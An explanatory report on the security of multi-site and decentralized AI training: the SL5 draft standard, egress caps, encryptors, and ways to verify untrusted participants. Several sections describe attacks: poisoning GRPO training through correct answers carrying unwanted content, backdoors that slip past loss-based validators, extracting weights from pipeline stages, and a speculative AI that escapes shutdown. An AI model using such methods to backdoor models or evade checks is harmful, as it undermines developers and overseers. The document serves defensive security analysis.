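| Each site separately, but any break-in opens the rest | 7.8% | 7.8% |

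Sharing lowers the first figure in the second row because some break-ins that would have happened separately now happen together. But for a pipeline developer, it raises the chance of losing the whole model from one in six million to one in a hundred. Separate administrators, passwords and key systems at each site lower that risk again, but a flaw in software the sites have in common would remain.

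### The weakest site

Sites are rarely equally secure. If three sites each have a 1% yearly risk of model theft and a fourth, in a rented building, has a 10% risk, the chance that the model is stolen from at least one of them in a year is 12.7%. Halving the risk at all three strong sites reduces this only to 11.3%, while halving it at the weak one reduces it to 7.8%. These figures are optimistic, because an attacker who knows which site is weak will concentrate on it.

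Intruders can also use a weak site to reach stronger ones. RAND describes a break-in at the Sands hotel company in which hackers first entered a poorly protected test server. There they found a senior engineer's credentials, which gave them access to the rest of the network. An intruder at a minor training site might likewise find credentials for the other sites, or send them harmful updates.

Sites with spare power may not be the easiest to secure. IAPS expects energy shortages and slow permitting to push many AI data centers outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable. But multi-site training could counter this trend if it let a developer combine several small sites at home instead of building one large campus abroad.

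### What outsiders can learn

To estimate these risks for a real run, an outsider would need to know how many sites hold the full model and who can log in to them. Public descriptions can leave even the first point unclear. Mehboob and Zink write that Microsoft's connected data centers divide the model among sites. Microsoft says that every GPU works on a slice of the data, which sounds more like data parallelism. Large runs usually combine the two methods, so neither description shows how many full copies there would be.

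Break-ins may also stay secret. According to IAPS, most AI companies don't have to report them, and OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no ties to a foreign government. Inspections against a common standard would help, but IAPS found no security standard written for AI data centers, and Guo and Tomlinson still described established standards as lacking in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* looks for gaps in widely used general standards and assumes that attackers will include capable states and sophisticated insiders.

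### Is one large campus safer?

Splitting one campus into four smaller sites adds fences, border equipment and long links, but it doesn't multiply every risk by four. A single campus with the same computing power would need about as many chips, servers and management processors as the four sites combined, from much the same suppliers, and might need nearly as many technicians. It would also have many entrances, and construction crews might come and go for years.

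The number of people with access to the weights need not grow much either. A developer could let the same small team manage the weights at every site and restrict local technicians to repairing hardware. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical.

The 7.8% figure also holds only if four sites face four times as many attempts as one. If an attacker can mount only one serious operation a year, and all the sites are equally secure, the risk stays at 2% regardless of the number of sites. If the attacker makes four independent attempts on a single campus, each with a 2% chance of success, the risk is also 7.8%. Additional sites help the attacker when it has resources to spare or when one site is easier to enter than the others, and a capable state is likely to have both advantages.

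Training at several sites is clearly better for keeping a run going. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for more data centers to increase redundancy, and Guo and Tomlinson count fault tolerance among the benefits of training across sites. If each of four sites holds a full copy of the model, a fire at one destroys neither the model nor the run. But a developer can protect the model against fire more cheaply by storing encrypted checkpoints in another building and keeping the keys elsewhere. This backup doesn't give thieves a second readable copy, whereas a second data-parallel training site has to decrypt the weights to use them.

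## Can multi-site training meet the strictest proposed security standard?

As drafted, the strictest public proposal for protecting AI models would rule out ordinary multi-site training of a developer's most capable models. It allows encrypted links between sites, but the machines that use the weights must stay in one facility, and hardware must limit how fast data leaves those machines. The reference run would need to send data millions of times faster than a limit strict enough to stop theft would allow.

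### Who wrote the draft

RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights defined five security levels. The highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), should withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, proposes specific requirements for reaching that level. The task force is a nonprofit project, founded in March 2025, that consults AI companies, data center operators and government security specialists. The draft's acknowledgments include senior security officers at OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement.

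The strictest proposed standard is meant to protect against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers could spend years and up to $1 billion on the operation, and use access that a state has built up over decades. The standard is intended mainly for a company whose AI is close to automating AI research, because other states would then have strong reasons to steal or sabotage the model.

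The draft is version 0.1, published in March 2026, and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chips. It is written as an overlay, a set of additions to NIST's general catalog of security controls, but it is not a NIST standard and nobody has to follow it. NIST's agenda for a July workshop (NIST, 2026) lists a talk on the draft and talks on other proposals, including a RAND standard for Security Level 3.

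Current practice is far from SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* acknowledges that today's best practices do not reach it. In the 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were between levels 2 and 3. Even level 3, which is meant to stop organized criminals and insiders, requires 262 controls and six to twelve months of work, according to RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026).

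### A network within a network

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, but it can join several data centers and offices over encrypted links, so researchers don't all have to work at the same site as the chips. Thiergart argued in her talk that few frontier engineers would agree to move to the desert.

This network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the machines with direct access to "covered" models, the ones the developer considers capable enough to need SL5 protection. The developer trains and runs covered models only in these enclaves.

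| | Wider SL5 network | Weight Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Can span many sites | One facility |
| Connection to other sites | Through two encryptors in series | No direct network link to another enclave |
| Large outgoing transfers | Over the encrypted links | On encrypted physical media |
| Software | Can include untested experiments in confined environments | Only tested and signed code |

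A developer may have enclaves at several sites. Every site in a data-parallel run would need one, and sites in a pipeline presumably would too. Less capable models can run outside the enclaves, so the draft seems to allow training those across sites.

### Two encryptors and a protected cable

Data traveling between sites on the SL5 network must pass through at least two encryptors from different manufacturers. The first device encrypts the data, and the second encrypts the result. At the other site, a matching pair removes the two layers in reverse order.

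A state that breaks the outer device gets only the ciphertext that the inner device produced. If it has planted a backdoor in the inner device, which handles plaintext, the outer device still encrypts whatever the inner one sends toward the fiber. The NSA calls this use of two encryption layers the "Rule of Two".

If a state has a 5% chance of knowing a usable flaw in each of the two products, and the chances are independent, it has a 0.25% chance of being able to break both. The real figure could be much higher, because the two manufacturers may use the same chip or software library, and one administrator may manage both sets of keys.

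Each encryptor must also meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a four-level US government standard for encryption modules. Level 3 includes protection against someone who opens the device to get its keys. The NSA certifies stronger "Type 1" encryptors for the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer those if the government cooperated, and they leave open whether Level 3 is enough against the adversary they consider.

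Another unsolved problem is how to provide backups for encryptors that fail closed, meaning they stop all traffic when they break so that no plaintext gets through. A link with two encryptors at each end depends on four devices. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link works 99.6% of the time, so it is down for about 35 hours a year.

Weight Enclave network traffic that leaves the secured area must also run through a protected distribution system, a hardened cable conduit with alarms. Secure government facilities normally need this only for unencrypted traffic, but the draft requires it for encrypted traffic too. Blocking access to the cable prevents a state from recording ciphertext to decrypt later. The draft's overview describes the conduit as a measure for nearby connections, and installing and monitoring one along a 2,100 km route would be impractical.

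### A cap on outgoing data

The draft's last line of defense is designed for the case where an attacker has already taken over computers inside the enclave. Hardware at the boundary limits how fast data can leave, and software can't raise the limit. As with a capped site that only generates samples, this works because a model is normally much larger than the text it produces.

Thiergart and colleagues don't propose a number, because the right cap depends on the size of the model and how long the developer wants a theft to take. If copying the reference run's 2 TB model should take a year, the cap is

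16 × 10¹² bits / 31.5 million seconds ≈ 0.5 Mb/s

At 4 bytes per token, that still allows about 16,000 tokens of text per second. As the draft suggests, developers could make better use of this bandwidth by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

A real cap might have to be lower, because a thief could first compress the weights to 4 bits each, often with little loss of quality, and copy the resulting 500 GB in three months. The cap also does little to protect small secrets. Thiergart pointed out in her talk that a valuable research method may be only a couple of lines of code.

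### Why training doesn't fit under the cap

In data parallelism, each exchange is as large as the model. The reference run sends 1.6 Tb/s in each direction, about three million times the 0.5 Mb/s cap. With 100 local steps between exchanges, it would still need about 32,000 times the cap. Even a single 2 TB exchange per day averages about 185 Mb/s, or 365 times the cap.

A larger or smaller model would have the same problem. If a full copy must take time T to leave the enclave, and each exchange is a fraction c of the model's size, exchanges must be at least

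c × T

apart. With T set to one year, the shortest intervals are:

| What the site sends | Size | Shortest interval |
|---|---|---|
| One 2-byte value per weight | 2 TB | 1 year |
| Only the sign of each value | 125 GB | 23 days |
| An adapter 0.1% as large as the model | 2 GB | 9 hours |

Loosening the cap enough to allow one full exchange a day would also let a thief take the whole model in a day. The draft calls for other controls when the data that must leave an enclave is not much smaller than the model, and it requires encrypted physical media for large transfers.

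### Training by courier

Thiergart and colleagues accept that this rule may make multi-site training infeasible. They offer one speculative alternative, reinforcement learning in which sites exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

For ordinary training on text, data volume would not be an obstacle, because the reference run's 2 TB difference fits on one disk. The delay is a much harder problem. At one step every 10 seconds, each site would take 8,640 local steps between daily exchanges. Steps in Epoch AI's hypothetical run last just under five seconds, so each of its sites would take more than 17,000.

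Published tests of low-communication training have used intervals much shorter than 8,640 steps. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo experiments exchanged each fragment of the model every 24 steps, 360 times as often. The experiment that joined three supercomputers used 1,000 local steps and produced a clearly worse model than training at one site. That small test can't show what 8,640 steps would do, but it gives no reason to expect a much longer interval to be harmless, and nobody appears to have tested one on a large model.

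A run of 100,000 steps would also combine its copies of the model only 11 times. DiLoCo's outer optimizer normally carries 90% of its momentum from one round to the next, so after 11 equal updates the momentum would reach only about 69% of its full strength. A developer would probably have to change the optimizer as well as the schedule.

The disk's travel time makes this worse. If the disk takes 12 hours to arrive and both sites wait for it, they lose 12 hours for every 24 hours of training. At the earlier estimate of $154,000 per idle hour for 100,000 GPUs, each exchange would cost about $1.8 million. If the sites keep training instead, each receives an update calculated from weights 4,320 steps old.

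Shorter trips would allow more frequent exchanges. Sites an hour's drive apart, such as WhiteFiber's two data centers in Georgia, could exchange disks every 1,000 steps, or about every 2.8 hours. Couriers are impractical for pipeline parallelism, because each piece of the batch has to cross between sites in both directions before the step can finish.

### Is reinforcement learning easier?

Reinforcement learning suits daily exchanges better because generating and scoring samples can make each step much longer. If a step takes ten minutes, a site completes 144 steps a day, well below the 1,000 in the supercomputer experiment, but if a step takes one minute, it completes 1,440.

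In Thiergart and colleagues' suggested arrangement, each site would presumably generate its own samples and train on them, so only the combined change to the weights would have to be sent between sites. However, the tests of low-communication training described above used fixed collections of text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, so copies that drift apart also learn from different data. There seems to be no published test of whether daily exchanges would keep the copies close enough.

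Separating the trainer from the sites that generate samples would be less promising. Suppose a disk with new weights takes 12 hours to reach a generating site, the site produces samples for a day, and another disk takes 12 hours to return. The trainer would then be learning from samples produced by a two-day-old model. At a million tokens per second, the day's samples would take up about 350 GB, which would fit on one disk but be far too much for the 0.5 Mb/s connection.

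Training only an adapter, a small set of extra weights, might remove the need for the courier. Each site would start with the same full model, and an adapter 0.1% of its size could leave the enclave every nine hours without exceeding the cap. The draft forbids direct links between enclaves but seems to allow small transfers through the wider SL5 network. It is uncertain whether adapters could replace full updates in a frontier run.

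### The risks of carrying disks

Physical media give staff an approved way to carry a model-sized amount of data out of an enclave every day. The hardware cap would delay a thief for a year, but a dishonest employee could take the same data out in a pocket. Security then depends much more on people and procedures. The draft requires two people to authorize sensitive operations on the weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. For transport, it requires only "appropriate physical safeguards".

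Encryption protects a lost or stolen disk as long as the keys travel separately. But a thief could copy the disk and return it. At 500 megabytes per second, copying 2 TB takes about 67 minutes, so a courier who left a bag unattended for that long might never learn of the theft. Tamper-evident packaging would help. So would sending only the changes to the weights, which are much less useful than the full weights to someone without the starting copy.

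Authentication tags would reveal any change to the encrypted data, and numbering each update would stop someone from substituting an old disk. Neither measure would protect the machine that reads the disk from malicious software in the disk's own electronics. NIST's catalog, which the draft builds on, lists portable storage devices as one way for malicious code to enter a system. A developer could read each disk on a simple, isolated machine that passes on only numbers in the expected format.

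Using couriers instead of fiber leaves no training link for outsiders to tap remotely or cut, and gives the receiving site time to test an update before using it. Such a test might catch crude sabotage by a compromised site but could miss a well-hidden backdoor.

### Can a long link be secured against a state?

Thiergart and colleagues list whether multi-site training can meet the strictest proposed standard as an open question. They are unsure whether even several validated encryptors in series would be enough, and they ask for security analysis and for ideas on how to train using physical media. If the encryptors prove sufficient, a later version of the standard could allow fast links between enclaves.

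One argument for allowing links between enclaves is that, with data parallelism, both enclaves already hold the model, so the updates they exchange don't give either one a model it lacks. The link mainly adds the risk that someone outside will read or alter the traffic. To do that, a state would have to defeat two different encryptors or get their keys.

But an encrypted checkpoint's safety depends on keys that are far smaller than the checkpoint. A state that has recorded the encrypted checkpoint needs only the two session keys to read it. At 256 bits each, they total 64 bytes, which an intruder could send through a 0.5 Mb/s cap in about a millisecond. Hardware that never releases its keys makes them much harder to steal, but the developer then has to trust that hardware. Encrypted disks have the same problem, so replacing fiber with couriers doesn't remove it.

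The decision depends on whether a developer is willing to rely on encryptors or wants a limit that holds even if they fail. Two well-managed encryptors are probably enough against criminals. Caution is reasonable against a state that can spend years tampering with suppliers, but the draft provides no evidence that such a state could defeat both devices or that couriers would be safer.

No one seems to have published a detailed answer. In August 2026, RAND published an SL5 design that it says developers could build with proven technology, but the design is for running finished models, so it avoids the problem of synchronizing a training run. NIST's draft on AI data centers, by Guo and Tomlinson, was open for comments until September 25, 2026.

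No version of the SL5 standard after 0.1 appears to be public. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an undated page from a research training program, lists the next version as future work. It also describes plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier developers and to measure how an air gap affects researchers' productivity. Its list of research topics does not include training across several sites.

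## What changes when strangers train a model together over the internet?

A company that owns all its training sites mostly has to guard against outsiders who gain access to its cables or buildings. In decentralized training, any participant may be an attacker. The organizer often knows a participant only by a cryptographic key, can't inspect the participant's machine, and may be paying the machine's owner. Encrypting the links does little to stop a malicious participant, because every participant already has the encryption keys.

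### Cheap names and paid work

Robust aggregation works only while honest participants outnumber bad ones. On an open network, one person can register under many names, which is called a Sybil attack. If 17 updates count in each round, someone with nine names has a majority. A banned attacker can also come back under a new name.

Payment attracts people who would rather not do the work. A free rider might copy another participant's update, send random numbers, or generate text with a cheaper model than the one it is paid to run. Penalties can deter free riders if the sums are right. Suppose each participant leaves a deposit D, the organizer audits a share a of the rounds, and skipping one round saves work worth s. Cheating then loses money on average if

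a × D > s

At an assumed $4 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs cost about $11 for a 21-minute round. With 1% of rounds audited, the deposit would have to exceed $1,100. A state that wanted to sabotage the model would be willing to lose that much, so penalties work much better against free riders than against saboteurs.

### The runs so far

| Run | Size and training | Participants | Who could join | Weights |
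|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens | Up to 14 machines at once, with 112 GPUs | Approved participants | Public |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect) | 32 billion weights, reinforcement learning on an existing model | A changing pool that generated samples | Anyone, for generating samples | Public |
| Consilience (Nous Research's Psyche network) | 40 billion weights, 1.2 trillion tokens | An approved group | Approved participants | Public |
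| Covenant-72B (Templar) | 72 billion weights, 1.1 trillion tokens | At least 70 identities, about 17 counted per round | Anyone with suitable hardware | Public |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis) | 8.6 billion weights, 500 billion tokens | 330 contributed machines | Anyone who passed automated checks | Contributors get only parts |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest well-documented training run that was open to strangers. The company Covenant AI ran it on Templar, a network that uses the Bittensor blockchain to coordinate and pay participants (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The paper gives 70 as a lower bound on the number of participants, because identities can change owners. But one owner can also hold several identities, so the number of independent people could be lower.

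On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, against 65.6% for LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model that Meta trained in ordinary data centers. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%, and Consilience scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing. Covenant-72B did slightly worse than LLaMA-2-70B on several other tests, and far more capable models existed by 2026, but the comparison is still good evidence that a training run open to strangers can produce a competent model.

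The company 0G Labs (2026) disputes the record, saying it trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025 using technology developed with China Mobile. Its press release is much weaker evidence of a large run by strangers, because the company was only then starting a public retraining and promising to release the weights when it finished. In July 2026, Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) still gave the record to a run with 72 billion weights.

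### Scoring an update by its effect on the model

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet. In each round, participants trained alone for 30 steps on assigned text, which took about 20 minutes, and uploaded their compressed differences to cloud storage. A program called the validator checked that each participant was working from the current model. For some of them, it also measured the model's loss L on a small batch of text before and after applying the participant's update Δᵢ. In simplified form, the score is

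L(θ) − L(θ − αΔᵢ)

where θ is the current set of weights and α scales the update. A positive score means that the update made the model better at predicting the text.

To catch copying, the validator compares the improvement on a participant's assigned text with the improvement on other text. An update that lowers the loss by 0.010 on the assigned text and 0.006 elsewhere is consistent with honest work, because a model usually improves most on the text it was just trained on. If the figures are reversed, the participant gets a negative score. A ranking kept over many rounds evens out luck. The validator then selects up to 20 updates and rescales them relative to their median size, so that one huge update can't dominate.

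Gauntlet's validator takes little compute to check updates, because it only runs the model on small batches and doesn't repeat the training. But everyone has to trust the validator, and it can catch a harmful update only if the update worsens the score on a small sample. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates and 16.9 had theirs counted. These figures don't show how well Gauntlet stops attackers, because nobody knows how many of the rejected participants were malicious, and some may have been slow or faulty.

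A backdoor could pass this test, because the validator's text is unlikely to contain the trigger. The pipeline backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues planted barely changed the loss on the main task. A participant could do the assigned work, nudge the model slightly toward a backdoor in every round, and still get paid.

### Recomputing the work

Verde, which Arun and colleagues at the company Gensyn published in 2025, settles disputes by recomputing as little as possible. The organizer gives the same job to at least two participants. If their results differ, a referee asks for hashes of the states they saved halfway through. If the hashes match, the disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. The referee keeps halving the remaining steps in this way and can find the first disputed step among 100,000 in about 17 comparisons. It then narrows the dispute to a single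 operation within that step, such as one matrix multiplication, and performs that operation to see who was right.

The referee needs very little computing power, but the organizer has to pay for all the work at least twice. Verde also doesn't work with the small rounding differences that are normal between chips. Gensyn's software removes these differences by making every chip add numbers in the same order, which slows the chips somewhat. There seems to be no public record of Verde settling disputes in a large training run.

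Verde identifies the wrong answer as long as one of the hired participants is honest. If one person controls all of them under different names, their false results match and no dispute arises. Like other forms of recomputation, Verde can't detect poisoned training data.

Random audits can check participants' work without repeating every computation. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov et al., 2021), participants combine their gradients with a robust rule, while a few, chosen at random in each step, recompute someone else's gradient instead of contributing their own. The group bans anyone who sends a wrong gradient or makes a false accusation. Newcomers must do correct work for a trial period before their gradients count. An attacker therefore needs computing power for every extra identity, which is a better defense against Sybil attacks than a deposit alone.

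In tests of the method, 7 of 16 participants attacked the training of an image classifier and a small language model, and training recovered once audits had removed the attackers. The method assumes an honest majority, public data and a random draw that nobody can predict or rig. An attacker can do some damage before an audit catches it, and it can wait until late in the run to attack. Nobody appears to have tested the method on a model close to the size of Covenant-72B.

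### Checking generated text

In reinforcement learning, participants can contribute text instead of gradients. The organizer then has to check whether the right model produced the text. Prime Intellect developed TOPLOC for this and used it in INTELLECT-2.

While generating text, a participant's software records the largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights runs the finished text through the model and compares the largest values it gets with the fingerprint, allowing for small rounding differences. Checking is up to 100 times faster than generating, because the model can process a finished text all at once but has to generate tokens one at a time.

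In Prime Intellect's tests, TOPLOC detected every substituted model, altered prompt and change of numerical precision, with no false alarms. But its fingerprint only proves that the right model processed the text. A participant can write the text by hand or generate it with another model, then run it once through the right model to get a valid fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore also checked whether the chosen tokens were plausible under the right model's own probabilities. Neither check stops a participant from generating many valid answers and submitting only those that suit its purpose.

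### Attacks through correct answers

Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, published what they believe are the first attacks on this kind of training. They studied GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model answers each question several times. If an answer earns reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its advantage is

(r − μ) / σ

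When an answer has a high advantage, the trainer makes every token in it more likely. The reward usually depends only on the format and the final result. An attacker can therefore submit a correct answer with unwanted content in the explanation, and the other participants' models learn both.

In the main experiments, one of four participants was malicious and the models had 1.5 billion weights. The table gives approximate results for the honest participants' models.

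| What the attacker taught | Result without a defense | Token-probability check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| A false piece of arithmetic | About 90% | Failed | Worked after about 50 rounds |
| Use of an attacker's code library | Over 50% | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | More than doubled the length | Failed | Failed |

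The first defense rejects an answer if any token is not among the shared model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. It takes little compute, but it only works if all participants have the same model. It missed the false arithmetic because the wrong digit was still in the top 50. It also missed the long answers because the attacker had generated them with the shared model and then selected them for length.

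The second defense uses a separate language model to judge whether each answer is correct and free of malicious content. The judge had 14 billion weights, over nine times as many as the models in training. It let through less than 4% of the attackers' answers in a separate test, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good ones. A larger judge accepted 96% of good answers but also accepted 37% of answers containing the irrelevant phrase.

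Attackers need to control fewer participants if each participant answers whole questions alone. Blagoev and colleagues found that the arithmetic attack stayed almost as effective in this setup as the share of malicious participants fell. When all participants answered the same questions, attacks failed at very low shares. An organizer can therefore get some protection by mixing several participants' answers to each question. If everyone used reproducible arithmetic like Verde's and published their random seeds, a checker could also regenerate each answer exactly, which would stop attackers from selecting the longest ones.

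The models were small, and the defenses have not been tested against attackers who knew about them and tried to fool the judge. The results are still a serious warning, because one careless reward rule was enough for the attack to work, and the attacker never had to send a false gradient.

### When secrecy matters less

Covenant AI published Covenant-72B's final weights and many intermediate ones under a license that lets anyone use them, and each participant held the whole model during the run. Someone who tapped a participant's internet connection would therefore have gained little except earlier access to the model. In a run like this, secrecy matters less than preventing anyone from replacing a participant's update, impersonating the validator or tampering with the files that everyone downloads.

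Participants' signing keys still need protection because they control money and reputation. The training text may need it too, since it can be private when hospitals or universities fine-tune a model together, and gradients from small batches can leak it. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, list privacy, trust and incentives among the unsolved problems of distributed training. Their experiments joined university sites, which are much easier to hold responsible than anonymous key holders, and trained models with at most about a billion weights.

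### Can people train a model that none of them holds?

Pluralis wants to prevent the people who train a model from getting all of its weights. If every participant could copy the finished model, nobody would need to pay the group for access, and the group could not recover the cost of training. Pluralis therefore uses pipeline parallelism, so each contributed machine holds only one stage of the model.

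An attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until it has seen every stage. Suppose it has a 1% chance of holding any given stage in each time period, independently of the others. With seven stages, the chance that it has collected all of them after T periods is

(1 − 0.99ᵀ)⁷

or about 4% after 100 periods and 96% after 500.

Long and colleagues designed their periodic weight changes to prevent this. In a much simplified model, one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next multiplies by 2, so together they multiply by 12. The two stages share a random number, say 3. The first multiplies its 6 by 3 to get 18, and the second divides its 2 by 3 to get 2/3. Together they still multiply by 12, but an attacker who combines the old 6 with the new 2/3 gets a model that multiplies by 4. Real stages use a large random matrix in place of the 3 and discard it afterward.

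The attacker then has to hold all the stages at nearly the same time. If q is its chance of holding a given stage in one period, the probability of success with S stages is roughly

(T − 2) × (3q)ˢ

If an attacker supplies 1% of a run's machines under false names (q = 1%), its estimated chance of success with seven stages and 500 periods is about one in 92 million. At q = 20%, however, the defense is nearly worthless. The formula then gives a number above 1, which means that the approximation has broken down and the attacker would very probably succeed.

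In tests on two small language models, with up to about a billion weights, 10,000 changes to the weights did not worsen text prediction at full precision. Changing the weights every 100 steps during training added 1.6% to the running time. These were simulations on a single machine. In a known attack, someone who observes the same input at both times can solve for the missing matrix. The team argues that an attacker could rarely arrange this and that a network could easily prevent it, which is plausible but untested on a live network.

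In Pluralis's 40-day public run, outside contributors could join only the five middle stages, while Pluralis ran the first and last. Pluralis's machines also did all the averaging within the stages and saved the checkpoints that newcomers downloaded, so the company could probably have assembled the whole model at any time. *Agora*, its account of the run, says that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but this holds at most for the outside contributors. *Agora* also acknowledges that the run was not fully decentralized.

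The Pluralis run doesn't appear to have tested the changing weights. Its machines used the AdamW optimizer, whereas Long and colleagues developed their training method for simpler optimizers that keep only one running average, and tested it with Muon. Pluralis relied on an admission service that tied machines to accounts, assigned their stages and issued short-lived credentials. This makes it harder to join repeatedly, but the service is a central authority, which the project eventually wants to do without. The service also checked that newcomers ran unmodified software, which is difficult to guarantee on a machine its owner fully controls.

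Trainers, the programs that pass data from stage to stage, could also leak the model, though more slowly. Whoever runs a trainer sees the inputs and outputs of every stage, and an attacker who collected enough of them could train imitations of the stages. Changing the weights would make this harder, because the intermediate results would change too, but an attacker could still collect a lot of data between changes.

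### Could such runs escape oversight?

Proposals to regulate AI through computing power assume that governments can find the few places able to train a frontier model. Estimates of training computation show how far decentralized runs are from that scale. A common rule is six operations per weight per token, which gives for Covenant-72B

6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

By the same rule, Consilience used about 2.9 × 10²³ operations, INTELLECT-1 about 6 × 10²² and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10²². Epoch AI's figures imply about 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run in 2025, which is roughly 1,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. The gap in late 2026 is probably wider, because leading developers have built larger clusters since. Covenant-72B used about one-twentieth of the 10²⁵ operations at which the European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

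The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer in 2025 that fears about oversight were overstated. They said that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for frontier training, even counting all their sites, and that governments can track chip purchases and cloud customers. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil said the internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier runs.

Erdil's argument has weakened since then. Covenant-72B's participants compressed their updates by a factor of more than 146 and exchanged them only every 30 steps, so communication took about 70 seconds of each 21-minute round. But their connections may have been faster than the ordinary-sounding 500 Mb/s download limit that Lidin and colleagues report. At that speed, a participant would need about ten minutes to download 19 other updates of 2 GB each. The reported 70 seconds makes more sense if the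 limit applied to each of a participant's eight GPUs, which would mean a 4 Gb/s connection.

The argument from chip ownership has held up better. Covenant-72B's participants each needed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, so about 135 chips contributed to a round on average. Matching the scale of Grok 4's training in the same time would take over 140,000 B200s. Hobbyists don't own that many, and anyone who wanted them would have to buy or rent them from companies that governments can question. Pluralis did use mostly consumer GPUs, but its run was about one-eighteenth the size of Covenant-72B's.

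Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, are more worried, and expect many more groups to become able to train models somewhat below the frontier. They warn that a developer could split its computing among several providers so that no single provider sees a reportable run, so they want providers to check who their customers are. Heim and Pilz suggest that cloud providers could share such information with one another through a government program. That would work for rented data centers, but only if governments set it up, and it would miss people who contribute their own chips.

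Kryś and colleagues' most alarming possibility, which they label speculative, is an AI system that nobody can govern or shut down. None of the runs so far comes close to that. A government that wanted to stop Covenant-72B could have gone to Covenant AI or to Cloudflare, which stored the updates, and Pluralis could have ended its run by switching off the first stage. Once an organizer publishes the weights, however, nobody can recall them. Long and colleagues acknowledge that if a finished model existed only in changing pieces on strangers' machines, with no central operator, nobody could inspect its weights for safety or disable it.

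Reinforcement learning could make the size comparison less reassuring. A group that downloads a strong published model doesn't have to repeat the most expensive part of its training, and strangers already generated the samples for further training in INTELLECT-2. Such a project doesn't need a huge campus or new fiber, the two things governments could most easily notice. How much capability reinforcement learning could add is uncertain, and Erdil said in 2025 that researchers did not yet understand it well.
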